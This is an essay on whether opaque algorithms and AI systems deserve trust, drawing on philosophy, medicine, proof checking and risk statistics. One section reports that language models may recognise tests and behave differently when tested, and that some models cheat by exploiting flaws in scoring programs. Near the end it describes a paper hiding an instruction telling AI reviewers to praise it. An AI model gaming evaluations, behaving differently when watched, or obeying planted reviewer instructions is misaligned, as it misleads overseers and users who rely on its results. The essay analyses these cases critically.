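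In *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, published in The Hedgehog Review, Michael Sacasas, who writes about technology and religion, explains why Bogost thinks this matters. People who talk this way come to see changes as inevitable when companies chose them, which "turns computers into gods". They also forget that a computer gives only one limited view of the world, and so treat its outputs "as scripture". A bank official makes the second mistake if he treats a credit score as the truth about an applicant, when it summarises only the records somebody happened to keep.

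The blog post *Algorithms Are Simplifications, Or Distortions* objects that such distinctions matter little to a person whose livelihood the numbers help to eliminate. Bogost doesn't deny these effects. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015), that we can admit the influence of algorithms without believing that "they rule the world". A harder problem for him is that his long lists could spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has any. A rejected loan applicant needs to know who could have changed the decision, and the security guards on his lists could not have. Sacasas offers a shorter list in *Resisting the Habits of the Algorithmic Mind*, which separates data, algorithms and devices. That at least distinguishes the company that supplied the applicant's records from the one that built the scoring system.

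### Magical and accurate at once

Bogost was writing about all software, including programs an engineer could read. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) discusses deep learning, where the mystery is harder to dismiss. The title refers to a way of talking that presents these systems as magical, because science can't yet explain them, and as able to detect what people are really like with unprecedented accuracy.

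The phrase plays on the sociologist Max Weber's claim that the modern world was disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believed in mysterious forces and thought they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell described its success as "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy.

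Russell was admitting ignorance and Rahimi was complaining about it; neither was trying to sell anything. Campolo and Crawford recognise that such talk goes well beyond marketing, and think it does the most harm when a system works well. An institution can then justify using the system by pointing to its accuracy and, if someone gets hurt, claim it couldn't have foreseen the harm because nobody can explain how the system works.

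One of their main examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford, who tried to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs. They took the pictures from a dating site where users had stated whom they were looking for, and used only white faces. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used these to classify it. They reported an accuracy of 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that people's faces reveal more about their orientation than the human brain can notice or make sense of.

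The 81% is less impressive than it sounds. The model was shown one gay man and one straight man and had to pick the gay one. Classifying strangers one at a time is much harder, because most of them are straight and even a modest error rate would mislabel many. Other researchers soon suggested that the model might be responding to glasses, make-up and camera angles, which people can easily see. Campolo and Crawford complain that talk of superhuman perception distracts people from such points, and from asking whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces at all. Wang and Kosinski replied that governments and companies already seemed to be using similar tools, so people needed a warning. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the study, but they could have given the warning without the claim about the human brain.

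Campolo and Crawford sometimes make AI systems sound less mysterious than they are. They say that AlphaGo analysed the patterns of "every possible move", which no computer could do in go. A reader who believed this would struggle to see why the program's odd move surprised anyone.

In *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024), the philosopher Damien Williams argues that religious language lets companies claim to have built something very powerful that they neither control nor bear responsibility for. He adds that supposed critics help them by repeating their grandest claims. O'Gieblyn is open to this charge for writing that AlphaGo "programmed itself", which leaves out DeepMind's engineers.

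*Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) presents the appeal to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility, though motives are hard to prove. After a mass shooting in Texas in November 2017, people who searched Google for the gunman found tweets full of misinformation. A Google spokesperson said that the tweets "surface based on our ranking algorithms" and were changing second by second. Poynter (2017) took this as blaming an algorithm, but the spokesperson also promised that Google would keep trying to improve its ranking of tweets, so the company was not claiming to be helpless. However, the statement left out who had decided to show unchecked tweets in search results.

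### Secrets that companies choose to keep

In his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, Frank Pasquale argues that much of the opacity surrounding search engines, credit scores and finance exists because firms want it. Some firms restrict access to the information. Others rely on trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements, or answer a demand for documents by handing over so many that nobody can find the important ones. Meanwhile, they collect more and more information about a public that can see little of what they do.

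Firms have a case for keeping their formulas from spammers and borrowers, but it doesn't apply to a regulator's inspectors. If Google published its exact ranking formula, spammers would use it to push their pages up the results. A loan applicant who knew everything a credit score rewards might raise her score without becoming any more likely to repay. Pasquale therefore proposes "qualified transparency", meaning disclosure to people who can examine a system and keep its secrets.

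Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* compares algorithms to bureaucracy, which in theory makes power orderly and consistent but in practice tends to make it unaccountable. Most people have met a clerk who says that the rules don't allow something. The clerk didn't write the rules, and the people who did aren't there to question. The comparison to bureaucracy explains the applicant's frustration about as well as the Book of Job does, and it also makes clear that somebody wrote the rules.

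### A refused loan in two vocabularies

Suppose a bank's neural network estimates from a woman's records that she has an 8% chance of defaulting on a loan. The bank turns her down because someone there decided to refuse every applicant above 6%, but an employee tells her that the algorithm rejected her. If the managers had set the limit at 10%, she would have received the loan with the same estimate.

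If a customer turned down by a bank's AI system thinks of the system as a higher intelligence, she will want to know what it saw in her. The bank employee doesn't know, so she is left to search her own life for the fault, as Job's friends urged him to do. If she thinks of the system as a tool the bank uses, she will ask different questions, and there are people who could answer them.

| What the bank says | What she asks of a higher power | What she asks of people | Whom she can ask |
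|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm rejected you." | What did it see in me? | Who set the limit at 6%, and why? | The head of lending |
| "It has learned from millions of loans." | How could I know better? | Did those loans include any to new bakeries? | The company that trained the system |
| "It is more accurate than our staff." | Why should I doubt it? | Who measured that, and on which borrowers? | The bank's risk department |
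| "Nobody here can change the decision." | What did I do to deserve this? | Who told the staff not to overrule it? | The branch manager |

The answers may disappoint her. The head of lending may have a good reason for the 6% limit, since a few defaults can wipe out the profit on many small loans. The bank and the company that built the system may blame each other, and whether the law entitles her to an answer is a separate matter. But a reason for the limit would give her something to argue with, unlike a remark about the system's vast intelligence.

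Longo and Kudina think the term "black box" can mislead people in much the same way as "God", because it suggests a self-contained agent that acts on us from outside, with its politics hidden inside. They compare this to a mistake the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The bakery loan supports their view, because an expert could examine the entire network without finding the 6% limit, which the managers set outside it.

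### What disclosure leaves unexplained

Even an honest bank may be unable to tell her why the network put her risk at 8% instead of 5%. Nobody wrote the network's weights, so the engineers could explain every line of the training program to her without reaching the reason for her score. Her case counts against the critic Mike Pepi's claim, in a Porchlight Books extract from his book *Against Platforms*, that people in her position can always trace a decision to its source because "every line of code has an author, and every author has a manager".

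Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which suits a trade secret better than a neural network. Several companies have already published the weights of large language models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has also released the training data and code for its OLMo models. Outsiders have learned a lot from these releases, but neither they nor the institute can fully explain how the models arrive at their answers. Campolo and Crawford's own evidence also suggests that disclosure isn't enough, since the researchers they quote speak of magic because they don't know why deep learning works so well.

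The applicant could learn the name of everyone involved in her case and still wonder whether they had good grounds for relying on an estimate none of them could explain, so the charge of blind faith is more than a confusion of words. The critics can answer that somebody chose to use an opaque network. That answer is strong if a simpler model would have predicted defaults nearly as well, because the bank then gave up its ability to explain its decisions for little gain in accuracy. It is weaker for tasks such as reading medical scans, where simple models that people can follow have generally done much worse.

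### Religious comparisons that keep people in view

O'Gieblyn agrees with these critics more than her talk of gods suggests. She too says it is easier to blame faulty algorithms than to face what they reveal about society. The data journalist Meredith Broussard makes a similar point in the Otago Daily Times' *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, using mortgage approvals as one example. She says more data won't fix these systems if the underlying problem is society. She also denies that they are "entirely unknowable black boxes", because auditors can measure their bias. An auditor could, for instance, submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the results, without understanding the model's weights.

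O'Gieblyn disagrees with the critics about what to ask next. She told Publishers Weekly that her book grew out of dissatisfaction with technology criticism that often concentrates on immediate economic or political consequences. The bakery owner's questions to the head of lending are about such consequences. They wouldn't lead her to O'Gieblyn's main question, which is why people find it so attractive to have a machine settle these matters.

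Sacasas thinks Bogost takes too simple a view of religion by treating it as reason's superstitious opposite. He cites the historian David Noble, who argued that religious hopes have driven Western technology for about a thousand years, and meant this literally. Some AI researchers have talked in religious terms. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a future civilisation converting the whole universe into "an extended thinking entity". Religious language describes Moravec quite accurately and doesn't hide him, but it is much less useful for describing a head of lending who wants fewer defaults.

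The word "idol" also draws attention to whoever made the idol. Church Life Journal's *The Image and the Idol* uses Augustine's writings on idols to discuss bias in AI, but it still lists ordinary sources of that bias, such as the training data and the way people interpret the results.

*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) avoids most of Bogost's objection by comparing technology companies with the Catholic Church, rather than AI with God. The Inquisition forced Galileo to recant, while a social media company can delete a post, cut off its author's advertising income or quietly show it to fewer people. The companies' penalties are far milder, but in both cases a small group decides which claims may circulate and justifies its power by appealing to a higher authority, whether scripture or data. This part of the comparison is sound, and it identifies people whom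 critics can question.

Their history is less reliable. They contrast hidden content moderation with public heresy trials, but the Inquisition tried Galileo behind closed doors and publicised only the outcome. They also say that believers in his time trusted the institution they relied on, whereas people now may rely on AI systems while openly distrusting them. Galileo is an awkward example of a trusting believer. He swore that he rejected the idea that the earth moves, but few historians think he had changed his mind.

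## The case that a good track record justifies trust without explanation

A bank that can't explain why its network put a bakery owner's risk of default at 8% may still be able to show that about 8% of past borrowers with the same estimate defaulted. It can check this without understanding the network. Some philosophers think such a record can justify trust on its own. They usually argue from medicine, where the stakes are higher than in lending and people have long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody knows.

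### Lithium and aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of the argument in 2019, citing lithium as an example. Doctors have prescribed it to steady patients' moods for more than half a century because patients who took it in trials did better than those who didn't, though researchers still don't know exactly why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with London but collect similar examples from other writers, including electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

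London's other main example is aspirin, which he says doctors prescribed for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. The gap was closer to seventy years, since Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. Still, few people think patients should have gone without aspirin until then.

London also argues that relying on explanations has harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, believing that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting it to protect them, but stopped early because those taking it were getting more lung cancer and dying more often. The explanations for both treatments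 would have satisfied most patients, but they were wrong. London concludes that when people understand causes this poorly, testing whether something works matters more than knowing why it should. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because patients may die of something that a more accurate model would have caught.

He makes this conditional on regulators approving a system for a particular task, as they approve a drug for a particular illness. Its makers should also test it on data from several places and run trials that compare it with ordinary care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. A doctor who trusts a system on these terms isn't showing blind faith, since she would stop using it if the results turned bad. But most opaque systems people use every day have never gone through anything like a drug trial, so London's argument doesn't cover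 them.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas long before neural networks worked well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' forecasts with those of a formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would pass a course. The formula did at least as well in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from psychology and medicine and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

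These results undermine the assumption that people who can give reasons are more likely to be right. They don't show that opaque methods are better, though, because many of the formulas were simple enough to work out on paper. A bank that cites Meehl to defend a neural network should say whether it tried a formula first.

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so it makes sense to ignore its prediction. Meehl accepted that such exceptions exist but thought clinicians saw them far too often and would usually do better to follow the formula.

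### Believing what nobody has checked personally

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that even experts often cannot examine the evidence for themselves. His argument offers a reply to an obvious objection to accepting an answer on its record, that a thoughtful person should look at the evidence herself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of charmed particles. No one of them could vouch for the whole experiment, so each accepted results from the others without having the evidence for them. Hardwig thought they were right to do so, and that insisting on thinking for oneself can be irrational when other people know more.

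Hardwig added in 1991 that scientists' dependence on one another rests partly on character, since a physicist has to trust that her colleagues didn't invent their data. That makes the argument harder to extend to machines, which have no honesty to rely on. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen cites Hardwig among the accounts of trust that philosophers of science widely accept, and argues that opaque AI poses a problem for them. A scientist can still trust the people who tested the system, but they may not be able to explain how it reached a particular result any better than she can.

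Under reliabilism, the only test of a process is whether it usually produces true beliefs, so the question of character doesn't arise. Its best-known defender, Alvin Goldman, compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine, in an example that *Grounds for trust* (2018) quotes at length. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if today's good cup came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck. This is true even if the person drinking it doesn't know how the machine works.

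Simple reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. It therefore counts someone who follows an accurate chatbot as justified in her beliefs, even if she has no evidence that the chatbot is accurate. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a reliable power of clairvoyance without realising it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but he has no reason to hold it, and most people feel that he shouldn't. The chatbot user's deference is blind in the same way, because she has no reason to think her source is reliable.

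The authors of *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, therefore add a requirement. They were writing about computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to follow, and they call their theory "computational reliabilism". A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, but anyone who claims that it is reliable has to give reasons. They list four sources of such reasons:

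- tests of the program against its equations, and of its results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the result survives small changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic

Each of these has to be reliable too. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, may be worthless if it places the first households with a random-number generator that isn't really random. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends, but a thermometer raises the same problem, because somebody had to calibrate it against another instrument.

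Durán later extended the theory from simulations to other algorithms. It fits neural networks less well, because physicists can defend the equations behind a weather simulation, whereas testers of a trained network can only check its answers against the facts. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine anyway, and they doubt that explanation would do better. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that shows which features of a mole led the first one to call it cancerous. The doctor now has an appealing picture, but she has no more reason to believe the second program than the first. This is a fair objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second program to explain it.

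Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds computational reliabilism too vague to guide a hospital's decisions. The theory defines a reliable system as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one and sets no minimum accuracy, so a system slightly better than a very unreliable predecessor would qualify.

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that reliability justifies believing a diagnosis but doesn't alone justify acting on it. A patient may have cancer and still have good reasons to refuse chemotherapy. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply that believing and acting are hard to separate when a system recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain. No record of correct answers could show that this tradeoff is right for a particular patient.

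### Whether machines face a stricter standard

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from machines often apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the workings of a judge's brain, and people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards without knowing it. If a hospital bans an opaque system, the decision goes back to a doctor who is also opaque and may be less accurate. London points out that the machine is easier to test than the doctor. A hospital can run it on ten thousand old scans overnight and repeat the test after every update, which is more testing than any radiologist would accept.

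Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied, in Grote's summary, that technical systems go wrong because of choices their designers made, and that somebody must be able to examine a system to correct those choices. A network's mistakes can also affect far more patients than a doctor's. A radiologist with a bad habit misleads only her own patients, and a colleague who doesn't share it may notice. If 400 hospitals use the same network, it makes the same mistake in all of them.

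These differences are good reasons to test machines more thoroughly than people, but weaker reasons to require explanations of their decisions, since testing can reveal a shared mistake whether or not anyone understands it. Zerilli and his colleagues are right that a doctor's decision isn't transparent just because she can talk about it.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

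On those figures, a patient should choose the machine. If she picks the human because he can explain himself, she lowers her chance of a cure by ten percentage points. Someone might knowingly accept that, but it would be hard to defend forcing it on everybody.

Hinton's example simply assumes that the 90% applies to the patient. Suppose instead that the machine cures 90% of cases like those in its training data but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, while the human cures 80% of both. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the machine's overall cure rate is

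0.9 × (1 − *u*) + 0.5 × *u* = 0.9 − 0.4*u*.

With one unfamiliar case in ten, the machine cures 86%, still well above the human's 80%. The two are equal when a quarter of the cases are unfamiliar, because 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.8. Beyond that the human does better, even though the machine's advertised cure rate may still be 90%.

A hospital could cure 87.5% of patients, more than either surgeon alone, by sending the familiar three-quarters to the machine and the rest to the human. Likewise, a patient who knows that her tumour is very unusual should choose the human even if the machine has the better average. But somebody has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. A broken leg obviously changes the forecast about the cinema, but it is much harder to see that a scan differs from the training scans in a way that affects a network's output, and the network may return a confident answer regardless.

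The two cure rates can also mislead if the surgeons treat different patients. In the invented figures below, the machine does worse than the human on both easy and hard cases, yet it has the better overall record because it rarely gets a hard case.

| Surgeon | Cures among easy cases | Cures among hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
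| Machine | 92% | 72% | 10% | 90% |

A trial that assigns patients to surgeons at random removes this problem, which is one reason London wants trials. But it doesn't settle which past patients a particular woman should compare herself with. The machine may have cured 90% of ten thousand people but only 28 of the 40 who had her kind of tumour. The smaller group resembles her more closely, but with only forty patients, the true cure rate for that group could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Opaque systems make it worse, because a doctor who doesn't know what a network responds to has to guess which similarities matter.

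### What a perfect record proves

A system that has never failed may still be less safe than it looks. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983.

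A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 operations without a death, and a single death raises the number needed to about 47,000. Few surgeons perform that many operations in a lifetime. A program can process that many scans in an afternoon, which helps anyone who wants to defend it by its record.

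However, the assumption of independence often fails. Thirty thousand scans from one hospital may all come from the same two scanners. They are strong evidence of how the system will do on the next scan from those machines, but very weak evidence of how it will do at a hospital that bought a different model of scanner.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a different difficulty, about errors too rare to have much effect on the error rate. Suppose a police face-recognition system is almost always right, but one day it makes a mistake so absurd that no person could have made it. He thinks this gives us grounds to stop calling the system reliable. Weighting errors by the harm they do would make a wrongful arrest count for much more than a missed match, but it would not fully capture why the absurd mistake is disturbing. Such a mistake suggests that the system was never recognising faces in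 the way people assumed, which casts doubt even on answers that looked fine.

### From one hospital to another

A doctor can usually expect a drug to work much as it did in a trial if the participants resembled her patients, because human bodies don't vary much from one town to the next. Grote argues that London's comparison between drugs and AI fails here. A network can do well at one hospital and badly at another in the same city because the second uses different cameras or labels its records differently. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data.

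An algorithm that stays the same can become wrong when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that has learned, correctly, that patients from a certain postcode tend to have more serious cancers, because there is a toxic factory nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still rates those patients as severe cases. Some of them have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. They recover, and the hospital records their treatment as a success. The mistake doesn't show up in the track record, and only a randomised trial would be likely to expose it.

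Real systems have gone wrong in less subtle ways. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that many networks for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on cues such as text printed on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. In Thailand, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed eye specialists in earlier tests. The light in some clinics was so poor that the system couldn't grade many of the photographs. The nurses could at least see that they had no result, whereas the X-ray networks' failure was harder to notice because they still gave answers.

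The best-known case in American hospitals concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* discusses what would justify a doctor in believing that a sepsis-prediction system is trustworthy. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, the company that supplied their electronic records. Epic had reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 76% to 83% of the time. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and raised alerts for 18% of everyone admitted.

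Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the 2021 figures aren't a reliable measure of what hospitals use now. In 2024, a newer Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues found a different problem with Epic's sepsis predictions. The model reached 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about the level of a coin toss when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

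Both studies support London's argument, because the researchers found the failures by comparing scores with what happened to patients, without needing to explain the model's reasoning. But many hospitals had relied for years on a record the seller had compiled, and nobody published a large independent test until 2021. A hospital that wants to trust a system on its record therefore has to collect some of that record itself.

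### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

Hatherley and colleagues think London is too quick to assume that accurate systems improve health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sensibly, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or follow it when they shouldn't. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted a tool to point out suspicious areas of a slide for them to examine, rather than one with maximum accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate system may do more good if doctors can interpret it. Borrowing London's phrase, they say that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice.

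Their point is sound in principle, and London partly concedes it by asking for trials that measure what happens to patients. In 2022 they could also say there was little evidence that patients benefited from even the most accurate systems, but there is more now. A Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system decided which mammograms needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, screening detected 29% more cancers and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in that group. The trial tested radiologists working with the system, so its results don't show how well the system would perform alone, but a hospital that bought it would be using the two together.

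A case from the 1990s shows more clearly what a track record can miss. Rich Caruana and his colleagues were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler, readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in those records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home based on the prediction could have killed them. The team decided not to use the network because they assumed it had learned the same pattern.

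London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under ordinary care. He says the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care, and he wants regulators to forbid untested uses. But somebody has to realise that predicting risk and deciding who needs care are different uses, and further tests on old records would only have confirmed the network's accuracy. A prospective trial would probably have found the problem, at some risk to the asthmatic patients in it. Caruana's team found it by reading the model, without harming anyone.

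This is a strong argument for using interpretable models where they perform nearly as well as black boxes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks they usually can, at least when the data come in meaningful categories such as age and blood pressure. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. Very simple models handle medical scans badly, but Grote sees promise in hybrids, such as a network that compares parts of a new mammogram with past cases, roughly as radiologists do.

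### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain accepts that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works, but he worries about what happens when a society accepts unexplained answers thousands of times. He calls the practice of taking answers now and leaving explanations for later "intellectual debt". Such debt can be well worth having, though the missing explanation may be needed at a bad moment.

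One risk is that nobody can predict how a system will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with high confidence. Years of correct answers about cats would not have revealed this weakness, because nobody had been trying to fool the classifier.

Another risk comes from systems that affect one another. Zittrain compares this with drug interactions. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs and a hundred drugs in 4,950, so testers soon fall behind, and doctors discover many bad combinations only when patients take them. He also cites a used biology book that two sellers listed on Amazon for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its own at 127.059% of the first's, so each round raised both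 prices by about 27%. The example shows that two programs can each have a good record alone and still produce absurd results together, though it is not really an example of opacity, since anyone could have understood the pricing rules.

Zittrain proposes recording where people have relied on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for the missing theory where the stakes are highest. The history of aspirin supports this proposal, since learning how the drug worked helped chemists look for other painkillers. The proposal is also more compatible with London's than the word "debt" suggests, because the hospital could use the system today, as London would allow, and record that it had done so, as Zittrain would ask.

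### Reading the record of a current AI model

A sepsis model does one job, but people use a large language model for thousands, many of which nobody has tested, so it is often unclear which of its past results should count. A model that is excellent at summarising contracts may be poor at spotting what they leave out. Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time a law firm has gathered a year of results, most may come from a version it no longer uses.

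The models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel engines to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A language model may have learned to do something similar without being programmed to, because tests often have recognisable signs. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour in response, but a clean safety record may describe only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. More results of the same kind wouldn't show how it behaves otherwise.

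People may disagree about how to count an AI system's results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures makes the estimate longer. METR does not regard the figures as robust. A customer who wants the work done should count cheating as failure, but the larger number is still useful to her as a sign that the model may be very good at making unfinished work look finished.

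None of this defeats the argument from track records for a system that does one stable job with measurable results, such as reading mammograms. For a general-purpose model, a company would do better to build its own record from the work it wants done. An accounting firm could mix invoices with known errors into an ordinary day's work and count how many of the errors the model finds. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally inserting a fake image of a gun into the scan of a bag.

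## The case that outputs can be checked even when the system is not understood

An accounting firm can learn how many errors a model usually misses by planting known errors in its invoices. This doesn't show whether the model read a particular invoice correctly, but a clerk can check that by adding up the figures. Where such a check exists, the clerk can rely on her own arithmetic without understanding the model or knowing its record.

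Checks are most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to test, as with the factors of a large number. In 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a number with 250 digits. The search took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but a laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors.

A small change in a claim can make it much harder to check. Suppose a system proposes a delivery route with 20 stops. The driver can check that the route is under 500 kilometres long by adding up the distances. That sum won't tell her whether a shorter route exists, and there are more than a million trillion possible routes, too many for her to compare. Other software could find out without trying them all, but then she would have to trust that software.

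### The four-colour theorem and Simon

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any map needing a fifth colour would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that none of these could occur in a smallest such map, a calculation nobody could check by hand.

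The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". Mathematicians had been able to check a proof by reading it, but now they had to accept a crucial step based on a report that a computer program had produced a particular result. Tymoczko thought this was more like reading the report of an experiment.

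Tymoczko compared the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem to the story of Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first. Then he starts saying that the proof of some minor step is too long to print but that he has verified it himself, and soon he says the same of whole theorems. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of his results, but they accept them all because he is so eminent, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised method of proof. Tymoczko denied that this was mathematics. He accepted the four-colour theorem because people had much better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon. But those grounds came from experience with machines, not from mathematics.

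Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people read through a proof to confirm that it is one, and that being readable in this way is not part of what makes it a proof. On that view, the computer changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long hand calculations also depend on experience, because the reader assumes that whoever did them was careful. Both replies are sound, but neither rules out a mistake in Appel and Haken's program, which had been written for this one job.

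In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the worry about the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem by using Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, to verify the entire argument. People who accept the theorem on that basis can trust a small checker that many others have used and examined, rather than a program that two mathematicians wrote for a single problem.

### How Lean checks a proof

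Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, is now the best-known program of this type. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how it works.

1. Someone defines the terms. A whole number *n* is even if *n* = *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*.
2. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language: if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
3. A person or an AI model supplies a proof. If *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*, then *m* + *n* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which has the required form.
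4. Lean expands the proof until every inference is explicit, including the rearrangement of the four terms.
5. A small program called the kernel compares each inference with a fixed list of logical rules. If a single one breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

The verdict of a proof checker's kernel does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. AI reviewers are easier to influence. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to give a good verdict.

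A kernel can still have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. An author can also leave a gap in a proof, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", or assume an extra axiom. Neither is hard to find, because Lean can list everything a proof assumes.

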